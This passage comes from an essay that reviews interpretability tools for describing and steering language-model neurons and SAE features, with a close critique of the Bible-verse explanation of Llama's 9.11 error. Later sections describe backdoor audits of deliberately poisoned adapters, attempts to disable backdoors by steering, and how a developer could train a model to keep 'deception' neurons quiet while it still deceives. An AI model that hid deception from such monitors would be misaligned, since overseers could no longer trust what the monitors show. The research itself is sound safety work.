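A successful repair is more convincing if the user chose the phrase in advance or tests the same intervention on new questions. The same caution applies to Transluce's demonstrations, including one about Llama's error of treating 9.11 as bigger than 9.8.

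### What other tools let a user do

OpenAI's NeuronViewer is only for browsing GPT-2's neurons, which is enough to catch a bad description but not to investigate a new conversation.

Neuronpedia has the widest range of functions. According to Neuronpedia, users can search more than 50 million units, either by the meaning of their descriptions or by running their own text through a model to see which units respond most. Most of these units are sparse dictionary features. Users can also steer models, adjusting the strength and random seed, and share a link to any unit's page. Programmers can do the same things through an API, and Neuronpedia added an option to send up to four prompts at a time, each with at most 256 tokens.

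Neuronpedia also labels each description with the name of the explainer and the prompting method. This is useful because explainers can disagree. For one feature of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the description by Gemini 2.0 Flash is the single word "the", while the one by o4-mini is about Christian doctrinal terms, especially references to the Bible, God and Christ. Both could be partly right, for instance if the feature is active on "the" in religious text. But a search for "Christianity" would match only the o4-mini description, and users of an interface that stored a single description would not see the disagreement.

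A ranked list doesn't show which units influence which, so it isn't enough for following a chain of steps inside the model. Anthropic released an open-source library that builds attribution graphs, which partially reveal the steps a model took towards an output. Neuronpedia hosts an interface where people can make these graphs for their own prompts. The site's newsletter, *The Residual Stream*, describes a later addition that lets users steer single nodes or groups of features from within the graph. A user who thinks the model went from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" can suppress the "Texas" group and see whether the answer changes.

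Goodfire's 2024 interface was closer to Monitor. It combined a chat window with an SAE trained on layer 19 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ranked the features by attribution, and let users turn them up or down. The company's test of its labels was more demanding than most. A language model had to use a feature's label to pick that feature's example out of four, where the other three came from features with similar labels. The test suits an interface because a user who searches for a concept usually gets several similar labels and has to choose among them.

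The labels were weakest for the most influential features. Many of these were active on punctuation or special tokens, and Claude, which wrote the labels, tended to describe the token rather than the information the feature carried about the context. Goodfire also removed a significant portion of the harmful features before release and offered safety researchers access on request. That was a reasonable precaution for a public chat tool, but it meant that ordinary users couldn't conclude that the model lacked a harmful concept just because it was missing from the interface.

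### New databases of neurons

Two years later, Goodfire built an atlas for exploring neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much newer and larger model than Monitor's Llama. The paper by Tigges and colleagues links to it. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks, called experts, for any one token. A neuron can therefore be inactive simply because the model sent the token to other experts. The researchers used agents to write descriptions by experiment, as MAIA did for image models.

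Neuron Lens, a database that appeared in October 2026, covers Gemma 4 12B and Qwen 3 8B. It builds on the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens that shows how a neuron's output vector affects the rest of the model. The R-lens replaces ordinary gradients with a modified kind called RelP. For example, a gated neuron's activation is the product of two terms, and multiplying each term by its ordinary gradient credits the whole product to both. RelP halves each term's share so that the two add up to the product.

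According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of such lenses, RelP's measured advantage is cleaner readings in early layers, where the J-lens is noisiest. Its lenses were each fitted on 25 prompts. Another collection, *jspace lenses*, used 100 for a different Gemma 4 model, E4B, and Anthropic's researchers used 1,000 for the original J-lens. So an output-side reading needs a record of where it came from as much as a written description does.

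*Neuron Persona Library* (2026) shows the effects of pushing individual neurons up or down, and doesn't include descriptions of them. It records how Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" with each of its 442,368 neurons pushed up and then down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 3.9%, the model identified itself as someone or something other than an AI. For example, it replied that it was a smallpox virus when neuron 271 of layer 7 was pushed up.

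These pushes are far stronger than any neuron needs to produce in normal use. The creators added the neuron's output vector to the residual stream, starting at 1.25 times the stream's median length, and reduced the strength only if the reply was incoherent. Under strong pushes, about a third of replies changed when the researchers processed the prompts in different batches, although 536 of 580 clear personas reproduced across three batch arrangements. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the replies, and no person has checked the labels. The library is a fun catalogue of directions that can derail one prompt, but I wouldn't use it to decide what neuron 271 normally does.

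| Tool | Subject model and units | What a user can do | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuronViewer | GPT-2 XL neurons | Browse | Descriptions, activation data, code |
| Monitor | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct neurons | Inspect a live prompt, steer | Code, descriptions, explainer and simulator weights |
| Goodfire's 2024 interface | Llama-3-8B-Instruct features | Inspect a live prompt, steer (until its closure) | Write-up; weights of later SAEs |
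| Neuronpedia | Units of many models, mostly features | Browse, inspect a live prompt, trace circuits, steer | Code, data exports, hosted service |
| Goodfire's neuron atlas | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B neurons | Browse | Atlas and paper |
| Neuron Lens | Gemma 4 12B and Qwen 3 8B neurons | Browse | Database |
| *Neuron Persona Library* | Qwen3-8B neurons | Browse and search recorded steering results | Replies as a download |

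### What happens when the developers move on

Goodfire deprecated its SAE interface and programming interface in February 2026. The SAEs it released with *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* are more durable because other people can host copies. Neuronpedia, for example, includes the SAE for the 70B model.

It is less clear whether Monitor still works. In November 2026, Transluce's *Research* page still listed the Monitor write-up, but the only product in the site's menu was Docent, which analyses records of what AI agents did, not neurons. In *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026), for example, Transluce used it to find that one coding model probably scored below its predecessor because it ran out of time more often. The Monitor listing doesn't guarantee a working service, so anyone who wants to rely on Monitor should plan to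 run a copy.

The code for running a private copy of Monitor is in Transluce's *observatory* (2024), under the permissive MIT licence. Even a private copy depends on outside companies, because it requires OpenAI and Anthropic access keys and a Hugging Face account that can download Llama. The project's GitHub page shows a last update on 16 March 2026 and four open issues. Transluce's explainer and simulator on Hugging Face haven't changed since October 2024. This looks like occasional upkeep of a finished project.

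By August 2026, 251 GitHub users had bookmarked Monitor's code, up from 71 in November 2024 and more than for any of Transluce's other listed projects. Bookmarks show that people were interested at some point, but not whether anyone got the code running. The evidence of use is clearer for the neuron descriptions, which Shone and Dunlap were still working with two years after their release.

Transluce's founders had argued that companies that build AI have a conflict of interest and can't be the main judges of its safety, so outsiders need open tools that they can examine and improve. One commenter on the announcement objected that the public will game any metric it can access, whereas someone who offers evaluation as a service at least knows how many times a lab attempted the test.

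The objection is partly right about Monitor. A developer with a copy could train a model until the neurons labelled "deception" stayed inactive, and the model might still deceive using neurons with other labels. But a secret tool can be wrong without anyone noticing. OpenAI had to publish its best-scoring descriptions before Huang and colleagues could show how inaccurate they were. I think outside checking matters more than secrecy when descriptions and interfaces are this error-prone, and an evaluator can still keep the test prompts private.

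Monitor needs a model's activations and gradients, so outsiders can't build a version of it for closed models, whose developers provide only text output. They can build one for Llama, but only Anthropic could build one for Claude, and only OpenAI could build one for GPT.

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) criticises interpretability methods for rarely connecting understanding to action. It proposes a system in which experts in other fields could ask about a model's behaviour, get an explanation in their own terms and request a specific correction, without knowing how the model works inside. Monitor does connect understanding to action, since a user who spots the rupee neurons can silence them immediately. But that user has to know what an activation is, decide which tokens to clamp, and recognise when a repair worked only by luck.

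## What steering by description shows about a model

Steering demonstrations are usually used to argue that X caused a model's behaviour, because the behaviour changed when researchers silenced the neurons described as X. The change is good evidence that those neurons influenced the output on those prompts, which a simulation score can't establish. Concluding that X caused the behaviour requires more evidence, because X is only a summary of the texts on which the neurons fire most strongly.

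The argument works only if silencing other equally active neurons doesn't have the same effect. Otherwise the result may only show that the model reacts to disruption. The description also has to be right about what the neurons do on the tested prompts, which may look nothing like the neurons' exemplars. The rest of the model has to keep working normally, and the effect has to appear on prompts that the researchers didn't use to find X.

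### Bible verses and the number 9.11

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. When Transluce's researchers examined this mistake in Monitor, they began to suspect neurons described as relating to Bible verses. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, so a model that treated the numbers as verse references would put 9.11 higher.

One test of steering by description used 1,280 comparison questions. It silenced the 500 neurons whose descriptions Monitor's search ranked closest to "Bible verses", about 0.1% of the model's neurons. Other runs silenced random neurons or a combined set that covered more than one concept.

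| Neurons silenced | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| 500 random neurons | 54–57% |
| 500 closest to "Bible verses" | 76% |
| Combined set | 79% or 77% |

Silencing the Bible neurons produced about 270 more correct answers, equal to nearly half of the roughly 576 that Llama had got wrong. With 1,280 questions, sampling error is about 2.7 points either way, so the random sets had no clear effect and the Bible set had a large one. The combined set may not have done any better than the Bible set. Transluce reports its accuracy as 79% in the table but 77% in the text. A one-point gain over the Bible set would be within sampling error, and a three-point gain would be borderline.

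Random neurons are an easy control to beat, though, because most of them are nearly inactive anyway. A rough measure of how much an intervention removes at one token is

amount removed = Σ |aᵢ| × ‖vᵢ‖

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, ‖vᵢ‖ is the length of its output vector, and the sum runs over the silenced neurons. A fairer control would use 500 neurons from the same layers, with unrelated descriptions and about the same total.

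Transluce also silenced sets of neurons for other concepts, and some, such as the set for climbing, had no effect. Climbing is a more interesting control because 5.11 is harder than 5.8 in the usual American grading system for rock climbs, which made it as plausible an explanation as scripture. The failure doesn't prove that climbing neurons play no part, since other neurons may have the same effect. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong.

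### Three doubts about the Bible explanation

Transluce's researchers raise the main objections themselves, the first being that silencing the Bible neurons may have helped by reducing distraction in general. Similarly, a small Qwen model's maths scores rose after GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, edited its weights. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the edit amounts to steering the model away from looping, a fault in which it repeats itself. The scores rose because the edit reduced this general fault. The climbing result counts against the broadest version of the distraction objection, provided the climbing neurons were active on the questions. Running the Bible intervention on unrelated tasks would be a better test, because less distraction should help there too.

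Polysemantic neurons are a harder problem. Choi and colleagues had already found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no biblical content, and a question about 9.8 and 9.11 is also text of that kind. Perhaps Llama partly represents the numbers as Bible verses. Or perhaps some of these neurons also respond to any two numbers separated by a punctuation mark. In that case, silencing "Bible" neurons fixes a mistake that has nothing to do with the Bible. The search could also have picked up neurons for numbered clauses or software versions.

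Steering gives the same result in all these cases, so researchers would have to look at when the neurons fire to tell them apart. Neurons that respond both to this question and to a verse quoted without its number would support the Bible explanation, unless they respond equally to "version 9.11".

The third objection is that the researchers used the same examples to find an explanation and to test it. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the gain, since the best of 100 useless sets of neurons would probably have scored only 58% or 59%. But the intervention might work on these questions and fail on others, and only testing it on new ones can rule that out.

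New questions should include pairs for which decimal order and verse order agree, such as 9.1 and 9.11, where 9.11 is higher in both. If silencing the neurons only stops Llama from using verse order, its accuracy should rise on pairs like 9.8 and 9.11 and stay the same on pairs like 9.1 and 9.11. Accuracy on pairs like 9.1 and 9.11 should fall if silencing the neurons makes Llama more likely to pick the number with fewer digits.

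The order of the two numbers also matters. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) tested models on comparing numbers written in different notations and found that Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, regardless of the values. A model with that habit would score well on a test where the larger number usually came second, even without comparing the values.

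### Later explanations of the same mistake

Other researchers have attributed number errors to how models represent or tokenize numbers, without mentioning the Bible. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) used probes and interventions to show that models represent a number digit by digit, with a separate circular pattern for each digit, rather than as a single quantity. Such a model has no overall value for 9.11 to compare with its value for 9.8. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the errors to tokenization. A model often receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", so it may compare 11 with the last token of 9.8.

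*Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) includes written working in which a Qwen model reasons that 11 is greater than 8, so .11 is greater than .8. This fits both accounts, because the ordinary mistake of reading decimals as whole numbers leads to the same wrong answer as verse order. Written reasoning also isn't a reliable record of what happened inside a model.

These accounts may be compatible with Transluce's result. Silencing neurons doesn't change how the tokenizer splits 9.11, but it led Llama to answer many more questions correctly, so the tokens can't force the mistake. They may make the wrong reading possible, while something else in the model makes it more likely. General weakness with numbers also seems to contribute. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, the open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters got between 50% and 70% of the comparisons right (guessing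 would get 50%). GPT-4.1 got more than 92% right, and its errors were concentrated on numbers close together.

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied the mistake in the same Llama model that Transluce used. Llama got "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" wrong in a question-and-answer format and nearly always wrong in the chat format, but right in a simpler format ending in "Answer:". The numbers were the same in all three formats, which is another reason to doubt that tokens are the whole cause.

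Sandoval then ran the model on a format that worked and one that failed, and copied the output of the layer-10 attention block from the first run into the second. This corrected the answer, and copying in the opposite direction reproduced the mistake. Copying the output of the layer-10 MLP didn't help, and copying the whole layer produced gibberish.

Parts of the paper are hard to trust. It reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, but the temperature was zero, so the model always chose its most likely token and repeating the same prompt added almost no information. Llama failed on two of five pairs of numbers, and the repair worked on one of those two, but the paper gives the success rate as 80%. According to the introduction, all 32 attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) are needed, but according to a later part, any eight even-numbered ones are enough. Head numbers are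 largely arbitrary labels, so a clean split between even and odd would be a strange coincidence and may be an artefact of the code.

Because the mistake depends on format, researchers could test the Bible explanation by measuring the same 500 neurons in the simple format, where Llama answers correctly. If the neurons are just as active there, their activity alone can't explain why the chat format fails. If they are barely active, the layer-10 attention block may be part of what turns them on, and Sandoval and Transluce may have interrupted the same process at different points. Many changes can fix the same mistake, so finding one that works doesn't show where the mistake began.

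### Nicholas Carlini, and Alice and Bob

In another demonstration, Transluce used steering to argue that Llama had more information about Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, than its normal answer revealed. But the steering may have supplied the information rather than uncovered it, because a model may well describe anybody as a security expert if someone strengthens its neurons for computer security. One control would be to apply the same steering to an invented name and to a real person in another field. Correct details that don't follow from the steered concept, such as the title of one of Carlini's papers, would be much better evidence that the model already had the information than the right profession would.

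Transluce also steered two characters, Alice and Bob, separately in the same text, which is possible because Monitor can clamp neurons at chosen tokens, such as a name. Comparing the two characters provides a partial control, because general damage to the model would probably affect both. Stronger evidence would require testing how often the effect stays with the intended character across many stories, and whether it survives swapping the names or their order. Even a reliable effect would show only that the model can use information placed at a character's name, not that it normally stores the same information there or that the chosen neurons normally supply it.

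### Tests against other methods

In Part 2 of their work, Shone and Dunlap compare neurons, chosen by their inputs and outputs, with other tools for safety tasks. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained steering methods did.

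Using the neurons required no further training or labels, whereas the trained methods need labelled examples or a learned dictionary. This advantage is smaller if nobody has described the model's neurons yet. The comparisons also show more about how useful the neurons are than about how the model works. A neuron that detects harmful text may not affect the answer, and adding a vector everywhere can change a model's behaviour even if the neuron it came from is inactive whenever the model behaves that way without steering.

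Shone and Dunlap studied the mechanism more directly by comparing each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. They studied models that researchers had deliberately given backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) and other unwanted traits. They found that finetuning reuses the functions neurons acquired in earlier training, which would explain why a description of the original neuron remains informative. They also found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

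An audit then tested whether this comparison could reveal behaviours unknown to the auditor. The figures come from a Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). The researchers assembled 68 LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weight changes from finetuning. Of these, 58 contained a hidden behaviour, such as a false belief or an assumption about the user's gender, and 10 were clean. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 three times with each set of tools, for a total of 174 audits per set.

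| Auditor's tools | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| Model outputs only | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the largest changes from finetuning | 61% |
| Both of these, plus neuron readings | 75% |

The second and third rows differ only in whether the auditor had neuron readings, which added 14 points, or about 24 more correct audits. One model would talk about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times.

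This is better evidence than a striking repair of one answer, since the researchers knew what each adapter had learned and the auditor didn't. But the percentages cover only the altered models, so they don't show how often the auditor raised false alarms on the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged the audits. It had the training descriptions to check them against, but human judges might have been stricter. An auditor can also use neurons as clues without knowing exactly how they produce the behaviour.

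### Controls that would turn a repair into evidence

Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *Ghost Hunt* why a control has to match the intervention. They tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by steering along a direction built from six questions that an earlier Anthropic study had used to detect backdoored models. This worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a real user wouldn't know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. Transluce's accuracy figures could miss side effects in the same way, so a fuller test would have Llama write ordinary text with the Bible neurons silenced.

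Another control is to steer units with similar descriptions one at a time. Anthropic's researchers, writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2026, collected ten groups of three to five sparse dictionary features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature had a steering effect on the chosen prompt. For a question about the colour of a sapphire, three features all seemed related to blue, but the exemplars of one were not specifically about blue. The 500 Bible neurons could be just as mixed. Researchers could silence half of them at a time to find which ones matter, and then read those neurons' exemplars. If the effect is spread across all 500, each half will account for part of it.

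Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions by ablating a neuron, then substituting activations that a model had predicted from the neuron's description. In the range where neurons fire strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage the method could have repaired. A description that missed the important activity would repair very little, so the test links a description to the neuron's effect.

Steering by description would be an awkward test for the Bible neurons. From the description "Bible verses", a simulator would probably predict no activity on a plain question about two decimals, so replacing the neurons' real activations with the predicted ones would be much the same as silencing them. The description doesn't predict the activity that contributes to Llama's mistake. The description could still be a useful clue, but the steering result can't confirm it.

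The effect of an intervention can also depend on its strength. Hewitt trained one vector to produce different behaviours at different strengths, and warns that a network may respond to any intervention in complex ways. Researchers could weaken the Bible neurons by a quarter, then by half, then switch them off, and track the probability of the right answer at each step. A steady rise would be easier to interpret than a jump at one setting. Strengthening the same neurons on questions that Llama gets right should also produce the mistake, as Sandoval's reverse swap did.

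Tests with matched control neurons and new questions should come first, since they would show whether these 500 neurons contribute to the mistake and whether the repair works beyond the original examples. Attributing the mistake to Bible verses would require examining the neurons themselves. They should fire on scripture even when it contains no numbers, fire more on the comparisons that Llama gets wrong, and stop firing when the prompt makes clear that 9.8 and 9.11 are decimals.

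## The case for describing sparse dictionary features instead of neurons

Neurons described as responding to Bible verses may also be active on a question about two decimals because each helps represent many things. Many interpretability researchers conclude that single neurons are the wrong units to describe, and that the features of a learned sparse dictionary are better.

### The argument from superposition

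The argument starts from superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons. If so, a typical neuron fires for many concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an influential study from Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Under this hypothesis, the combinations would be cleaner units than neurons, if an algorithm could find them.

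A toy example shows how a sparse dictionary finds features. Suppose two neurons represent three concepts. Concept A produces the activations (1, 0), B produces (0, 1) and C produces (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron fires for both A and C, so no single label fits it. If both neurons read 0.7, C could be present at full strength, or A and B could both be present at 0.7. A sparse dictionary picks C because that takes one active feature instead of two. This is usually right if A and B rarely occur together, but it is wrong whenever they do.

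So the last step requires not just that neurons are polysemantic, but also that concepts are sparse and correspond to fixed directions. Hewitt's steering experiments give reason to doubt that concepts always correspond to fixed directions. Findings from 2026 also cast doubt on whether neurons are as polysemantic as the argument implies.

Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models whose neurons would each represent a single feature, by allowing very few neurons to be active at once. The neurons were still polysemantic, and a small example shows why. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron and must predict the next token in four equally common situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in the first situation, the model predicts that token perfectly but must guess among three tokens otherwise, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires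 in two of the situations, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two situations, even without superposition. For this reason, the researchers left the model unchanged and trained a second network to interpret it.

### SAEs and transcoders

An SAE rebuilds an activation vector x from its feature activations f:

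x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is the dictionary vector of one feature, b is a learned offset, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, with λ setting the balance between them. (Later versions often replace the second term with a fixed limit on the number of active features.)

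A transcoder is a sparse substitute for an MLP layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

TC(x) = W₂z + b₂

and train it to minimise

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

An SAE is trained to reproduce its own input, while a transcoder is trained to reproduce the MLP's output from the MLP's input, x. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, gives the example of a layer that mainly handles word forms. A transcoder's features for that layer would mostly concern word forms, whereas an SAE's features would also have to cover everything else in its input vector.

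A transcoder is really a wider MLP whose hidden units rarely fire, so its features resemble neurons. Each has one vector that determines when it fires and another that it adds to the output. This makes connections between layers easy to calculate. The direct contribution of feature i to a later feature j at the same token is

zᵢ × (outputᵢ · inputⱼ)

Unlike zᵢ, the dot product is the same for every prompt, so it describes the model's general behaviour. With a similar calculation, Dunefsky and colleagues worked out from the weights alone which tokens most strongly activate one GPT-2 feature. The top five were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests a feature for surnames, mostly Polish ones. Transcoder features also seemed no harder to interpret than SAE features. In a blind comparison of 50 features of each kind, the researchers found 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE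 features interpretable.

### The evidence that features are easier to describe

Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE with 4,096 features on the activations of the 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer transformer. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. Where its activation was above 5, the share was 98%. When the researchers looked for a similar neuron, they found only one with any Arabic among its top 20 examples, and just one of those 20 had Arabic in it. Someone who described all 512 neurons from their top examples would probably never have learned that the model had a feature specific to Arabic script.

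To compare typical units, one author rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. The examples came from the whole range of activations, because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to a single concept when only their strongest activations are shown. Bricken and colleagues regarded a rating above 8 as quite interpretable. The median rating was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 means that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis.

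The features' effects on the model's output were also easier to predict. Claude was given a description of what activated a unit and had to judge whether the unit would make a particular token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The gap is large, but the ratings depend on one person's judgement and leave out the 11% of features that never or almost never fired. A one-layer model is also an unfavorable test of neurons, since its 512 neurons must perform all the computation that a larger model divides among many layers.

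Paulo and colleagues made the comparison in full-sized models. They counted a neuron as active only when it was among the 32 most active at a token, which raised the neurons' scores a little. These are median scores on the two yes-or-no tests, fuzzing and detection:

| Units described | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 262,000 residual stream features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 262,000 MLP features | 0.79 | 0.79 |
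| Llama-3.1-8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B, neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Descriptions assigned at random | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The size of the dictionary explains little of this, because the Gemma dictionary with 16,000 features still beat the neurons easily. The Llama neurons did barely better than chance when Paulo and colleagues tested each description across the whole range of activations. Transluce's descriptions of the same model passed Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test 89.8% of the time, but that test required only that the peak activation be higher on matching sentences than on others. A neuron can have a clear theme at its strongest activations and none at weaker ones. SAE training removes much of the weak activity, so features have less of this lower range to describe.

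### What it takes to describe a whole model this way

Dictionary features require extra training, while neurons are already part of the model. Bricken and colleagues trained their dictionary on 8 billion activation vectors from one small layer. New models need new dictionaries, and Neuronpedia lists separate ones for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3.

In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, with two sizes at each of four places in each of the 32 layers. The table shows how many units that produces and what describing them would cost at Transluce's price of 2.3 cents per description.

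| Set of units | Descriptions needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP neurons, both polarities | 917,504 | $21,000 |
| One place per layer, small dictionaries | 1.05 million | $24,000 |
| One place per layer, large dictionaries | 4.19 million | $97,000 |
| All 256 dictionaries | 20.97 million | $483,000 |

The number of features alone is a weak objection to dictionaries. Nobody needs all 21 million features, since the sets overlap heavily, and describing one small dictionary per layer would cost about as much as describing the neurons. Even describing all 21 million would cost only about $4,200 at Paulo and colleagues' rate of $200 per million features.

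A more serious problem is that the features leave out information the model uses. When He and colleagues replaced the residual stream after one middle layer with a large dictionary's reconstruction, the model's loss rose by 0.162, equivalent to cutting the probability of each correct next token by about 15%. In the chat version of the model, the loss rose by only 0.090. Researchers who steer with an SAE usually add the reconstruction error back so that the model keeps working properly, but then the model uses information that no feature describes. Larger dictionaries reduce the error. Bricken and colleagues' main SAE preserved 79% of the MLP's benefit to the model's predictions, and one with 131,072 features and a weaker sparsity penalty preserved 94.5%.

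Larger dictionaries also contain different features. In a dictionary of 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. With 4,096 features they found three, one of which fired on single digits within base64 text, and with 16,384 they found many more, a pattern called feature splitting. In one of their dictionaries, over a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues see a small dictionary as a summary of a larger one. This is a reasonable way to use it, but it means that the number of concepts a layer represents depends on the dictionary.

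Splitting can also leave gaps in where the general feature fires. The Arabic script feature failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", where a narrower Arabic feature fired instead. Researchers call this absorption. The sparsity penalty encourages it because one feature that stands for both "Arabic" and "al-" incurs a smaller penalty than two features firing together. Automated descriptions can miss these gaps because exemplars show only where a feature fires. An explainer would write "Arabic script", and a reader who later saw the feature inactive might wrongly conclude that the text contained no Arabic.

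Finally, the features a dictionary learns depend on chance. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, warn that a dictionary isn't guaranteed to be complete, citing Paulo and Belrose's paper "Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features". Some features do recur. When Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random starting point, its dictionary had an Arabic feature whose activations correlated at 0.91 with the original's. But they chose that feature partly because it was easy to study, so the match doesn't show that the rest of the dictionary would recur.

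"Every neuron" and "every feature" are therefore different kinds of claim. The MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions, so a database with an entry for every neuron accounts for every source of that output, even if many entries are poor and the attention blocks are missing. A database of every feature covers one dictionary from one training run. It has no entry for the reconstruction error or for concepts that the dictionary missed, and some of its entries may be blank. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 15% of the features in Paulo and colleagues' larger Gemma dictionary never fired, so they had no exemplars. (On text closer to what the dictionary was trained on, the figure was 1%.)

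### Comparisons with simple baselines

Clearer units should help with tasks such as detecting a concept in a text or steering a model towards it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both on two Gemma models, with 500 concepts for each layer studied. The concepts came from the labels of SAE features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly matched it.

One of the rival methods is very simple. It takes the model's activations on 72 texts that contain the concept and 72 that don't, and subtracts one average from the other:

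w = average(with concept) − average(without concept)

This difference in means was among the best methods for detecting concepts. Prompting worked best for steering, followed by finetuning. The SAEs weren't competitive at either task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested SAEs on predicting labels from a model's activations across many datasets, and they also failed to beat simple baselines.

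Jørgensen and Hansen blame much of the poor steering on the automated descriptions. They instead matched features to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They kept up to 50 of the best matches from each forum and chose a steering strength for each feature. On several forums, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA finetuning, though less well than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a slightly unfair comparison, because developers train chat models to follow prompts.

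Their result shows that some features steer well and that a bad description can hide this. It doesn't show that the average feature steers well, because they kept only the best matches. Even with the original labels, the selected features steered better than randomly chosen ones, so selection explains part of the gain.

A dictionary can turn up a concept that nobody thought to look for, while prompting and difference in means both require someone to name the concept in advance. Neuron descriptions have the same advantage. A dictionary that loses to prompting may still be better than neurons, but neither of these steering comparisons tested that.

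### Why Transluce began with neurons

Choi and colleagues said they chose neurons because the descriptions were already useful for understanding the model and didn't require training SAEs first. They didn't claim that neurons were the better unit. Their pipeline works on neurons or SAE features, and they left it to later research to find out which units suit which tasks.

They also saw a possible use for the mixing. If superposition makes "bible" neurons fire on text unrelated to the Bible, the overlap is part of how the model computes its answer and could cause some of its mistakes. A dictionary that separated the Bible from decimals would give each a cleaner description, but someone investigating why Llama confuses the two might need to see the neurons they share.

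## Evidence on whether single neurons are adequate units of description

In 2026, several research groups argued that neurons are not just convenient units to describe but good ones. Their evidence bears on three questions:

- Does a behaviour depend on few enough neurons that someone could read about all of them?
- Does each neuron have a role that a short description can state?
- Do learned features capture something that the model uses and its neurons miss?

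According to the superposition argument, models spread concepts thinly across neurons. If so, a behaviour should depend on a great many neurons, most of those neurons should have no role we can name, and a learned dictionary should improve greatly on neurons as a way to describe the model.

### How many neurons one behaviour needs

Arora and colleagues looked for the circuit that makes Llama-3.1-8B choose the right verb, such as "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". Some of their test sentences put a second noun in the way, as in "The secretaries near the cars". They measured the model's preference as

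m = score of the right verb − score of the wrong verb

To test a circuit, they set every neuron outside it to its average activation and let the attention blocks run normally. Faithfulness is the share of the preference that survives:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with all neurons averaged) / (normal m − m with all neurons averaged)

Completeness has the same formula, except that the researchers average the neurons inside the circuit and leave the others alone. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better. Suppose m is normally 4 and drops to 0.5 when the researchers average all neurons. If m is 3.8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is (3.8 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5), or 0.94. If m is 0.6 with only the circuit averaged, completeness is (0.6 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5), or 0.03. High faithfulness with high completeness would suggest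 that neurons outside the circuit can do the same job.

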